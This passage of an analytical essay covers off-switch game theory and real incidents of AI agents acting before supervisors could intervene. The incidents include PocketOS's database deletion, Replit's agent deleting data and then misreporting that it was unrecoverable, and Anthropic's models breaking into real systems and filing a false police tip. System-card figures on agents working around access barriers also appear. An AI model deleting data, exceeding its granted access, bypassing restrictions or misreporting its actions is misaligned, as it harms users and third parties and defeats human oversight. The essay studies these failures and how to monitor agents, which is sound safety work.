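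This works only if her answer depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot would do better to act.

### Acting at once and disabling the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot's option of acting at once as bypassing human oversight, for example by disabling the off switch. Acting while the supervisor is out of the room would also bypass oversight. In the game, these are the same move because they have the same payoff.

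This makes the theorem stronger in one respect, because a robot that meets the theorem's conditions asks before it acts, which the requirements of Soares and colleagues would not make it do.

When the conditions fail, the difference between acting at once and disabling the switch matters. A robot that acts at once leaves the switch working. In a one-round game, it has no reason to disable the switch, because its action is finished before the supervisor can press it. Protecting the switch from tampering would not stop such a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible version of the game in which the robot incurs a penalty for disabling the switch. That would discourage sabotage, but it would not affect a robot that acted first.

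### A supervisor who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car is likely to choose the right action and the toddler isn't, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the robot's best move for any belief and any rate of human error. In the example above, suppose the supervisor wrongly refuses a good action with probability f and wrongly approves a bad one with probability m. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − f) − 6m, and the robot should wait as long as this is more than 1. If both kinds of error are equally likely, waiting is better as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If she approves everything, waiting is worth the same as acting. If she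 refuses everything, waiting is worth nothing, and the robot acts without her. If she never approves a bad action, the robot does better to wait as long as she refuses fewer than six in seven good ones.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer supervisor mistakes it takes to make acting the better choice. If the robot puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1% instead of 30%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 9.9. Acting is then worth more than waiting if the supervisor errs more than about 2% of the time.

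Wängberg and colleagues also point out that people may decide wrongly because they can't process the data fast enough, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. If an opportunity lasts a second and the supervisor needs a minute to answer, waiting for her has the same effect as a refusal. A long review gap can therefore be a reason for the robot not to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. A robot that is too unsure will struggle to work out which actions are worth proposing, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

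### The cost of asking

In the original game, the robot loses nothing by asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that in practice the supervisor has to listen and think while the robot stands idle. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an AI learns what a human wants while helping her.) If asking lowers the value of waiting from 7 to 7 − c in the example, and acting is still worth 1, the robot acts first once c is more than 6.

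For any action that looks good on average, this threshold equals the harm the robot expects a perfect supervisor to prevent. It falls to 0.2 for the robot that puts the chance of losing 20 at 1%, but rises to 5 if that 1% is a chance of losing 500. This is reassuring about irreversible actions, since a robot should be willing to wait longer when it could lose more. But the threshold depends on the robot's own estimate of the risk. If the real chance of losing 20 is 30% and the robot thinks it is 1%, it will act rather than lose 0.3 by waiting, and will end up 5.7 worse off on average.

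An AI should clearly do some things without asking. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that is safe but practically useless because it asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. The best robot in their version of the game sometimes takes an action of uncertain value without asking, but still shuts off if told to. They are unsure whether to call it corrigible and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The less corrigible robots in their examples usually pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has rejected. Freedman and Gleave find this somewhat reassuring, but it offers little reassurance when the human never saw the plan.

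Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot does better to ignore her and propose the other action in the next round. Letting her answer "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this, because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game.

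A harder problem is that people judge long plans badly. Freedman and Gleave suggest having the human approve small steps instead, much as Farquhar and colleagues do with MONA. But a plan with a hundred steps then needs a hundred questions, and a robot that weighs the burden of asking will start to skip some.

### The File Deletion Game

The supervisor in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their version, the supervisor and her AI assistant may each know something that the other doesn't. They found that the assistant can then do best by acting without asking, even if asking takes no time or effort and the supervisor always makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

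In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop it, but it can't tell her which kind it has. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

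| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, which is why it scores −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses, which yields 0. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she approves. This policy is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

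Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1, an average of 1. When the assistant asks about modern code, she refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves on version 2.0, which yields 5, an average of 2.5. This policy is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4 on average, more than any other policy.

All of the improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused for fear of a crash that legacy code can't cause. The other three combinations have the same outcome under both policies. For example, legacy code runs on version 2.0 either way, because she would have approved it. But half of all jobs now finish before she hears about them, and she would have refused half of those. These faits accomplis leave her better off on average.

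The assistant wouldn't need to act alone if it could say "legacy" or "modern" when it asked. The supervisor could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the supervisor everything it has observed. If the supervisor can instead tell the assistant everything she has observed, it can make every decision itself without loss.

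The effects of partial communication are less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that can't send any messages always asks, one with two messages to choose from almost never asks, and one with three can always ask without losing anything.

### When better information reduces deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can ask less often when its supervisor knows more. Another variant of the game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

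| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, she can see only the first digit of the version number. She approves if it is 2 and refuses if it is 1, because running code of an unknown type loses on average. The assistant's best policy is always to ask, which is worth 1.

Suppose she can now see the whole number. Her best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two. This suits type B but is wrong for type A on both older versions, because she would refuse it on 1.0, where it helps, and approve it on 1.1, where it does harm. The assistant therefore does better by running type A without asking. The average rises to 4/3, but in one case in six, type A now runs on version 1.1 at a loss of 2, which her old refusal would have prevented.

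Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. For example, a bug-fixing assistant may have a user who is either a novice or an expert, and only the user knows which. The user's code has few, some or many bugs. Repairing it is worth 2, 3 or 4 for a novice and −4, −1 or 2 for an expert. If the assistant can tell the three levels apart, it repairs code with many bugs without asking, since both kinds of user benefit, and otherwise asks. If it can't tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to ask only when there are few bugs. It then also repairs an expert's code with some bugs, at a loss of 1, and the average value falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

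Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what can happen, and don't know how often it does. But the effects of extra information occur even when the supervisor draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant asked.

A supervisor's trust can also discourage an AI from asking questions. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the AI and its supervisor each have private knowledge, and asking carries a penalty. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and that the grab would lose 840 on average, mostly because the stack would probably fall into the aisle. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and otherwise expects to gain 430, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and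 would allow it. The robot foresees that asking would incur a penalty of 100 and bring no benefit, so it doesn't ask.

If they had agreed beforehand that a question means danger, she would have stopped the grab, and they would have lost only the 100. The example depends partly on the rules of Tong's game, in which the robot can only proceed or ask. In the original game, the robot could also have switched itself off. Tong also shows that the operator can learn over several rounds, either from the robot's questions or from the outcomes, though some stacks may have to fall before she learns from outcomes.

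### What the assumptions mean for a real supervisor

Garber and colleagues assume that the AI and its supervisor have the same payoffs, that they play only one round, and that the supervisor is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do the same in their main theorem. A real supervisor can't count on any of these assumptions holding.

The assistant and the human in the File Deletion Game share the same payoffs, so the assistant bypasses her only for her benefit. An assistant that was slightly wrong about her preferences might follow the same policy and run whatever it mistakenly believed she would want.

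The payoffs also ignore any wish she has to be asked, since running the code is worth the same whether or not she approved it. If each run without permission lowered her payoff by more than 1 point, the best policy would be to drop legacy code without telling her and ask only about modern code, for an average of 1.25. This policy avoids faits accomplis, but the files stay in place even when the assistant had code that would have deleted them.

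Because the game has only one round, she can't respond to a bad surprise by changing the AI's permissions or retraining it. Real supervisors can, and much of the value of correction comes from preventing the next mistake, though these changes can't restore the deleted files.

A tired supervisor may start approving everything, whereas a rational one answers her fortieth question of the day as carefully as the first. If the supervisor approves everything, asking her is worth no more to the AI than acting without asking.

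The robot's starting beliefs may also be wrong. Ryan Carey raised this in a 2017 reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised in *New paper: “Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework”*. He argued that an AI's obedience to shutdown commands should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, instead of on all its beliefs about human preferences. In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed about your plain tastes, and it would see little point in asking you before it acts.

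Even a robot with correct beliefs can stop asking the human, because it needs her answer less as it learns more about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the human isn't the only source of information, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a result by Smitha Milli and others that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot acting on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally.

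### Telling the robot her preferences first

A supervisor could try to tell the robot what she likes before it acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses this arrangement. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here, the supervisor sends a list of her choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses the list to estimate her tastes and comes up with a new recipe. It then decides whether to make it, ask her about it, or stick with the old one.

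The conclusions are close to those of the original game. If she is rational and messages are free, the robot never does worse by asking. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will ask only if it is uncertain about her tastes. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 slightly unreliable choices. The robot never asked about the new recipe when it kept only its best estimate of her tastes, but it sometimes asked when it also tracked its uncertainty.

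Her message gives her some influence before the robot acts, but it isn't a decision about the new recipe, and the robot still chooses whether to ask her for one. If asking carries any penalty and the robot is certain of her tastes, it never asks, even if she is infallible. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages. But some of the penalty may come from delay, and people can't waive that part. Benavoli and colleagues also treat not asking as disabling the off switch, so their model doesn't distinguish sabotage from acting first.

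*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the human's message. This helps if she already knows she wants the robot off, but not if she would object only after hearing about the recipe.

### Making an agent accept updates

The robot in the off-switch game defers because its goal is to satisfy its supervisor's preferences, and nobody knows how to ensure that an AI has this goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a method for converting almost any goal into a version that gives an agent no reason to resist updates, including being shut down or having its goal changed.

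In Hudson's running example, an agent has to reach a target but must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Pressing a button off to one side prevents such requests. The agent detours to press the button if designers penalise it for refusing to shut down, and deliberately triggers the request if they reward it for shutting down.

Hudson's solution first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing updates in other ways. The solution then changes the agent's reward for each action to what the action would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus, δ, if the agent actually accepts them.

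In an invented example, going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent goes straight there and refuses. Under the new goal, with δ = 0.1, going straight there and accepting is worth 10.1, compared with 10 for refusing and at most 9.1 for the detour, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

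Hudson tested this in a simple simulated grid with both genuine and illegitimate shutdown signals. The agent was supposed to disable only the illegitimate ones. The transformed agent usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

The method removes one motive for faits accomplis. An agent that receives reward as though it could refuse every update gains nothing by finishing a job before an update arrives. The agent arranging the office move, for example, would no longer have a reason to give up the lease today in case its supervisor changes its goal tomorrow.

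The transformed agent would still give up the lease today if that was the cheapest plan. Under Hudson's conditions, it can take the same actions as the original until an update signal arrives. Hudson counts this as a strength, since the agent becomes corrigible without performing worse. But if the original goal favours a harmful and irreversible action, so does the new one. The transformed agent has no reason to resist an override partway through an action, so an override could save a pear tree that takes all afternoon to fell. It would come too late for files that take a second to delete. Hudson acknowledges that permanent damage may occur before an update and suggests further research on incentives for caution.

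Nayebi's agent, by contrast, loses reward for acting without waiting, whatever it believes about its supervisor's wishes. In the File Deletion Game, it would always ask, and would earn 1 point per job instead of 7/4. This protects the supervisor's right to decide before anything happens, in exchange for the lower payoff and any burden the questions place on her.

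## The PocketOS database: deletion in nine seconds

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customers. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on what the agent did and differ mainly on who should have prevented it.

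### What the agent did

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes without touching the live system (called production). Partway through, it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch.

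To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. The volume held both the production database and its backups, so both were lost.

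Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, but the deletion had already finished. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from card payments, calendars and emails.

### How much data PocketOS recovered

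News reports conflict on how much data was recovered. The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, reported a partial restoration with significant gaps. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also treated those months as lost.

All three match what Crane wrote on Saturday, but later that weekend he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Cooper also told ABC News that the data had been recovered, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), and both men said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The reports of permanent loss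 are therefore wrong, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of events like a fire or hardware failure. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. For about two days, he was in effect facing a fait accompli. The data came back, but his customers had already gone without it that Saturday.

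The rescue also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same help after a command inside its database wiped its contents. One respondent wrote that the two cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a whole volume. If PocketOS's agent had emptied the database without deleting the volume, the loss might have been permanent.

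### Why the agent's instructions didn't help

The agent had instructions to defer, including a rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply. Nothing suggests that the agent went looking for a gap in the rule, though this looks a little like the nearest unblocked strategy. A sensible employee with the same instruction would have realised that it applied even more strongly to a database.

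The rule was also only text in the model's prompt, and no other part of the system checked the agent's commands against it before they ran. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it acknowledged the rule. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and should have asked him first. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as an admission on the record.

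The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question like Crane's by generating a plausible reply to the conversation so far, which here included the deletion and a demand for an explanation. It could well have produced the same apology whatever had caused the deletion. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself, and a commenter on The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, wrote that the text proves little except that language models can write convincing confessions. Investigators could use the log to check parts of the apology, such as whether the agent read Railway's documentation first, but not whether it had "guessed".

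Why the agent deleted the volume matters for the design of a deference drive. If the agent mistook the volume for a disposable test disk, a drive based on imagined disapproval might not have stopped it, because it would have imagined Crane judging a harmless clean-up. If it suspected that the volume was live and went ahead anyway, a stronger deference drive could have helped. Rerunning the task with the live volume clearly labelled would help show which explanation is right.

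The deletion looks like a mistake. Neither account suggests that the agent hurried to finish before Crane could refuse, or that it tried to hide anything. The incident shows that an agent's mistake can happen too quickly for a supervisor to stop it, but it is not evidence that AI agents deliberately exploit the review gap.

Crane also describes a Cursor incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Unlike that agent, PocketOS's agent never received an order to stop.

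### Speed, confirmation, permissions and backups

The deletion was final as soon as it happened, which mattered more than the nine seconds that made the headlines. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but no time to undo one made through its API. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he could easily have saved the database if the 48-hour delay had applied. Without it, he would have been too late even if the deletion had taken five minutes. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and now delays the deletion of backups too.

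Crane also complains that Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation. A simple confirmation step might have achieved little, since an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. Several commenters on The Daily WTF made this point, and Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message. One commenter described an Amazon cloud feature that lets customers lock important resources, so that deleting one takes a request to unlock it and then another to delete it. The lock stops an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to unlock anything.

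Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. But Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

A narrower token might not have saved the database. A staging-only token presumably couldn't have deleted a production volume, but Crane needed production access to manage his live service's domains. He needed a limit on what the token could do in production, and workspace, project and environment limits only control where a token works. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps is described as having such detailed permissions.

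Backups largely determine whether a deletion is permanent. The backups stored on the deleted volume were useless in this situation, as Railway's documentation had warned. The offsite backups worked, but a supervisor who doesn't know that a backup exists has to act as if the data were gone.

### Was the operator at fault?

Many developers blamed Crane. One commenter on The Daily WTF wrote that the failure "really belongs entirely to PocketOS". In this view, Crane left a powerful token where an agent could read it, failed to learn how his hosting company's backups worked, and kept no regular copies elsewhere. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an AI permission to delete volumes.

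Crane argues that he used the most capable model available, gave it explicit safety rules, and never knowingly gave it that permission. Railway's admission about its token process supports him on the last point. The critics have a stronger case on backups, because a business that can't operate without its database needs an independent copy whether or not it uses AI.

But the PocketOS deletion was not unusual. Another commenter, who works in technical support for a cloud storage company, described an "astonishing" number of frantic emails from customers who had deleted all their data and backups, or whose AI had done so. If so many customers make this mistake, telling them to be more careful probably won't prevent the next case. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

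### Similar incidents

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He reported that it deleted a production database with records of more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data. A mistaken report like this can turn a reversible action into a fait accompli. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

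In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The title quotes the AI and means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." This time the backups saved only part of the data.

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 are less thoroughly reported. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A cap on the number of deletions could interrupt an agent partway through, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season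 and months of work. Early reports about PocketOS also described a permanent loss, so this one deserves some caution.

### How often models take destructive actions

Individual incidents don't show how common the behaviour is. AI developers measure it before releasing a model and publish some of the results in documents called system cards.

The PocketOS model did not have an especially bad record for its time. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of material from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6, and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. This is a large improvement, but an agent that works all day may face many such situations. If each were independent and as hard as the test, Opus 4.6 would probably fail at least once in the first nine, and Mythos Preview at least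 once in the first 87.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated so that the models would be likely to make mistakes, but each task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without the default confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

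| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The problem looks solved for destructive actions, but even Astra with the policy made unauthorised payments in 4.3% of the relevant tests, and a payment or an email can be as hard to take back as a deletion. Like Crane's rules, the policy is a set of instructions, so it also depends on the model following them.

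Another OpenAI test is closer to what happened at PocketOS. The model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and OpenAI records whether it respects the barrier or looks for a way around it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside safeguards that might have blocked the attempts. Still, PocketOS's agent also began with a credential problem in a test environment, where the stakes looked low.

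Anthropic's recent system cards are less specific. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated six days before Antipov's report, covers monitored use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in order to finish the user's task. This figure doesn't measure deletions, but a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 attempts in every hundred million completions, and a single request deleted the PocketOS database.

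## Anthropic's 2026 report: actions discovered after the fact

Jer Crane knew within ten minutes that an AI agent had deleted PocketOS's database, but Anthropic took 72 days to find out that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic described the false tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an October 9 report on what its Claude models did on real websites and servers. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request.

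Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some cases a model ran commands on somebody else's server, or reached data that normally required a fee or special access. In others it got round limits on its own browsing tools. These cases resemble the nearest unblocked strategy more than the PocketOS deletion did, because the models were blocked and found another way to reach the same goal. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to finish before anyone could object.

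Some of the form submissions look like plain mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission and apparently meant to, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

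### How Anthropic found the actions

On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models write and do. It started with those from cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system meant to be cut off from the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

That first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

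Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic looked for the less serious cases only after its search for more break-ins had found none. The false tip surfaced on September 28. It is unclear whether the scan of 481 million transcripts missed it or passed over it as minor.

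The number of these actions is also unclear. Rijo notes that Anthropic gives no total, no number of transcripts reviewed and no share of runs in which a model misbehaved. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* does give one figure, reporting that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The department never processed them. Anthropic is still searching other transcripts, including those from its own everyday use of Claude, so any total would be provisional.

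### The false murder tip

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday, July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page had a witness form on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", naming a street mentioned on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Claude asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

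The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open an account, log in anywhere, type in personal details or send "anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A sensible person would have seen that inventing a witness to a murder was worse than several of the forbidden actions. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The blank contact fields fit that interpretation, but a detective who received the tip would have had no way of knowing it was example content.

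No detective received the tip, because either the tip or its notification email went to spam. Police officials haven't explained why, and accounts differ on which it was. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes a tip stored in police records whose notification email went to spam. In the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), police found the tip itself in the site's records, marked as spam. The missing contact details may have triggered a filter, but those fields were optional, and a site for murder witnesses is presumably meant to accept anonymous tips. Without an explanation, nobody can assume that the next false tip would go to spam too.

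Anthropic told the police on October 7, nine days after finding the tip and 81 days after Claude sent it. The department hadn't known about it until then. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police went public just before Anthropic did, in the interests of "full government transparency and accountability". The police found no sign of a breach of their systems but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to find the tip, so reporting it immediately would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

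### Why stopping afterwards is different from refusing

When Anthropic found the tip, it stopped the automated test that had produced it. It later switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably, and it is changing how it trains Claude. These steps may well protect other police departments, but Claude had already sent this tip before anyone had the chance to refuse it.

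If a member of staff had seen the tip before it went out, she could have rejected it in a few seconds, and the police would never have been involved. Afterwards, the best she could do was retract it, and how much a retraction helps depends on the recipient's situation. Suppose the tip had reached a detective who spent August asking residents about a stranger on their street. A retraction in October would end the questioning, but neither it nor a sincere apology would restore the month he had lost or undo the suspicion that had fallen on a neighbour who happened to be out that night.

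The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news story citing Bloomberg, includes a statement in which the US government's new AI oversight body relayed Anthropic's assurance that the events were in the past and the activity had stopped. This assurance is useful, but it would be true of almost any fait accompli.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the incidents by calling for an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorised person pause a model in the middle of a task. Someone has to be watching to use such a brake, and nobody at Anthropic was watching this test. When nobody is watching, the only check before an action is the agent's own judgement, which sometimes works. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, in one of the break-ins disclosed in July, an unreleased model called off its attack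 when it realised that the target was a real organisation.

### Counting unreviewed actions

The number of actions that build up before a review is the rate of action multiplied by the review gap:

N = λT

λ is the number of actions per unit of time, and T is the time between reviews. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day. If its supervisor reviews them once a week, 60,480 have accumulated by the time she looks. The first has been in place for seven days and the last for a few seconds.

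If one action in 10,000 is harmful, she will find about six each week. At the same rate, a gap of 72 days would cover 622,080 actions, about 62 of them harmful. An agent ten times as fast would need a review about every 17 hours to keep each review at 60,480 actions.

If the supervisor spends a minute on each action, she will need 1,008 hours, or about 25 working weeks, to review one week's actions. She will fall further behind every week unless she reads only a sample or has software do the reading.

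A random sample works well for catching bad habits. Suppose she reads 1% of each day's actions, about 86, and the agent does something wrong in one of every hundred actions. She has about a 58% chance of seeing an example on the first day and more than a 99% chance within a week. Once she finds one, she can search the logs for others, so the gap also shrinks for actions outside her sample.

A single unusual action has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If it isn't, it goes undiscovered until someone searches for it or an outsider complains. The murder tip may have been such an action. A targeted search, like Anthropic's search for web addresses, improves the odds of finding what the searchers thought to look for, but helps much less with anything else.

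Even a quick review of the log is more useful for some actions than others. A visa application may sit in a queue for weeks, so a supervisor who reads the log the same evening can still withdraw it. If the agent has emailed a journalist, she can't take the email back, and reading the log that evening only lets her find out sooner.

Those actions have to be stopped before they happen. One way is to require approval in advance. Another is to block them automatically, as does the classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When it detects a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic's other monitors check transcripts afterwards. The classifier might not have stopped the murder tip, since that test was supposed to use the internet.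 Anthropic says its newer tools blocked every case described in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

### A study of agents under reduced supervision

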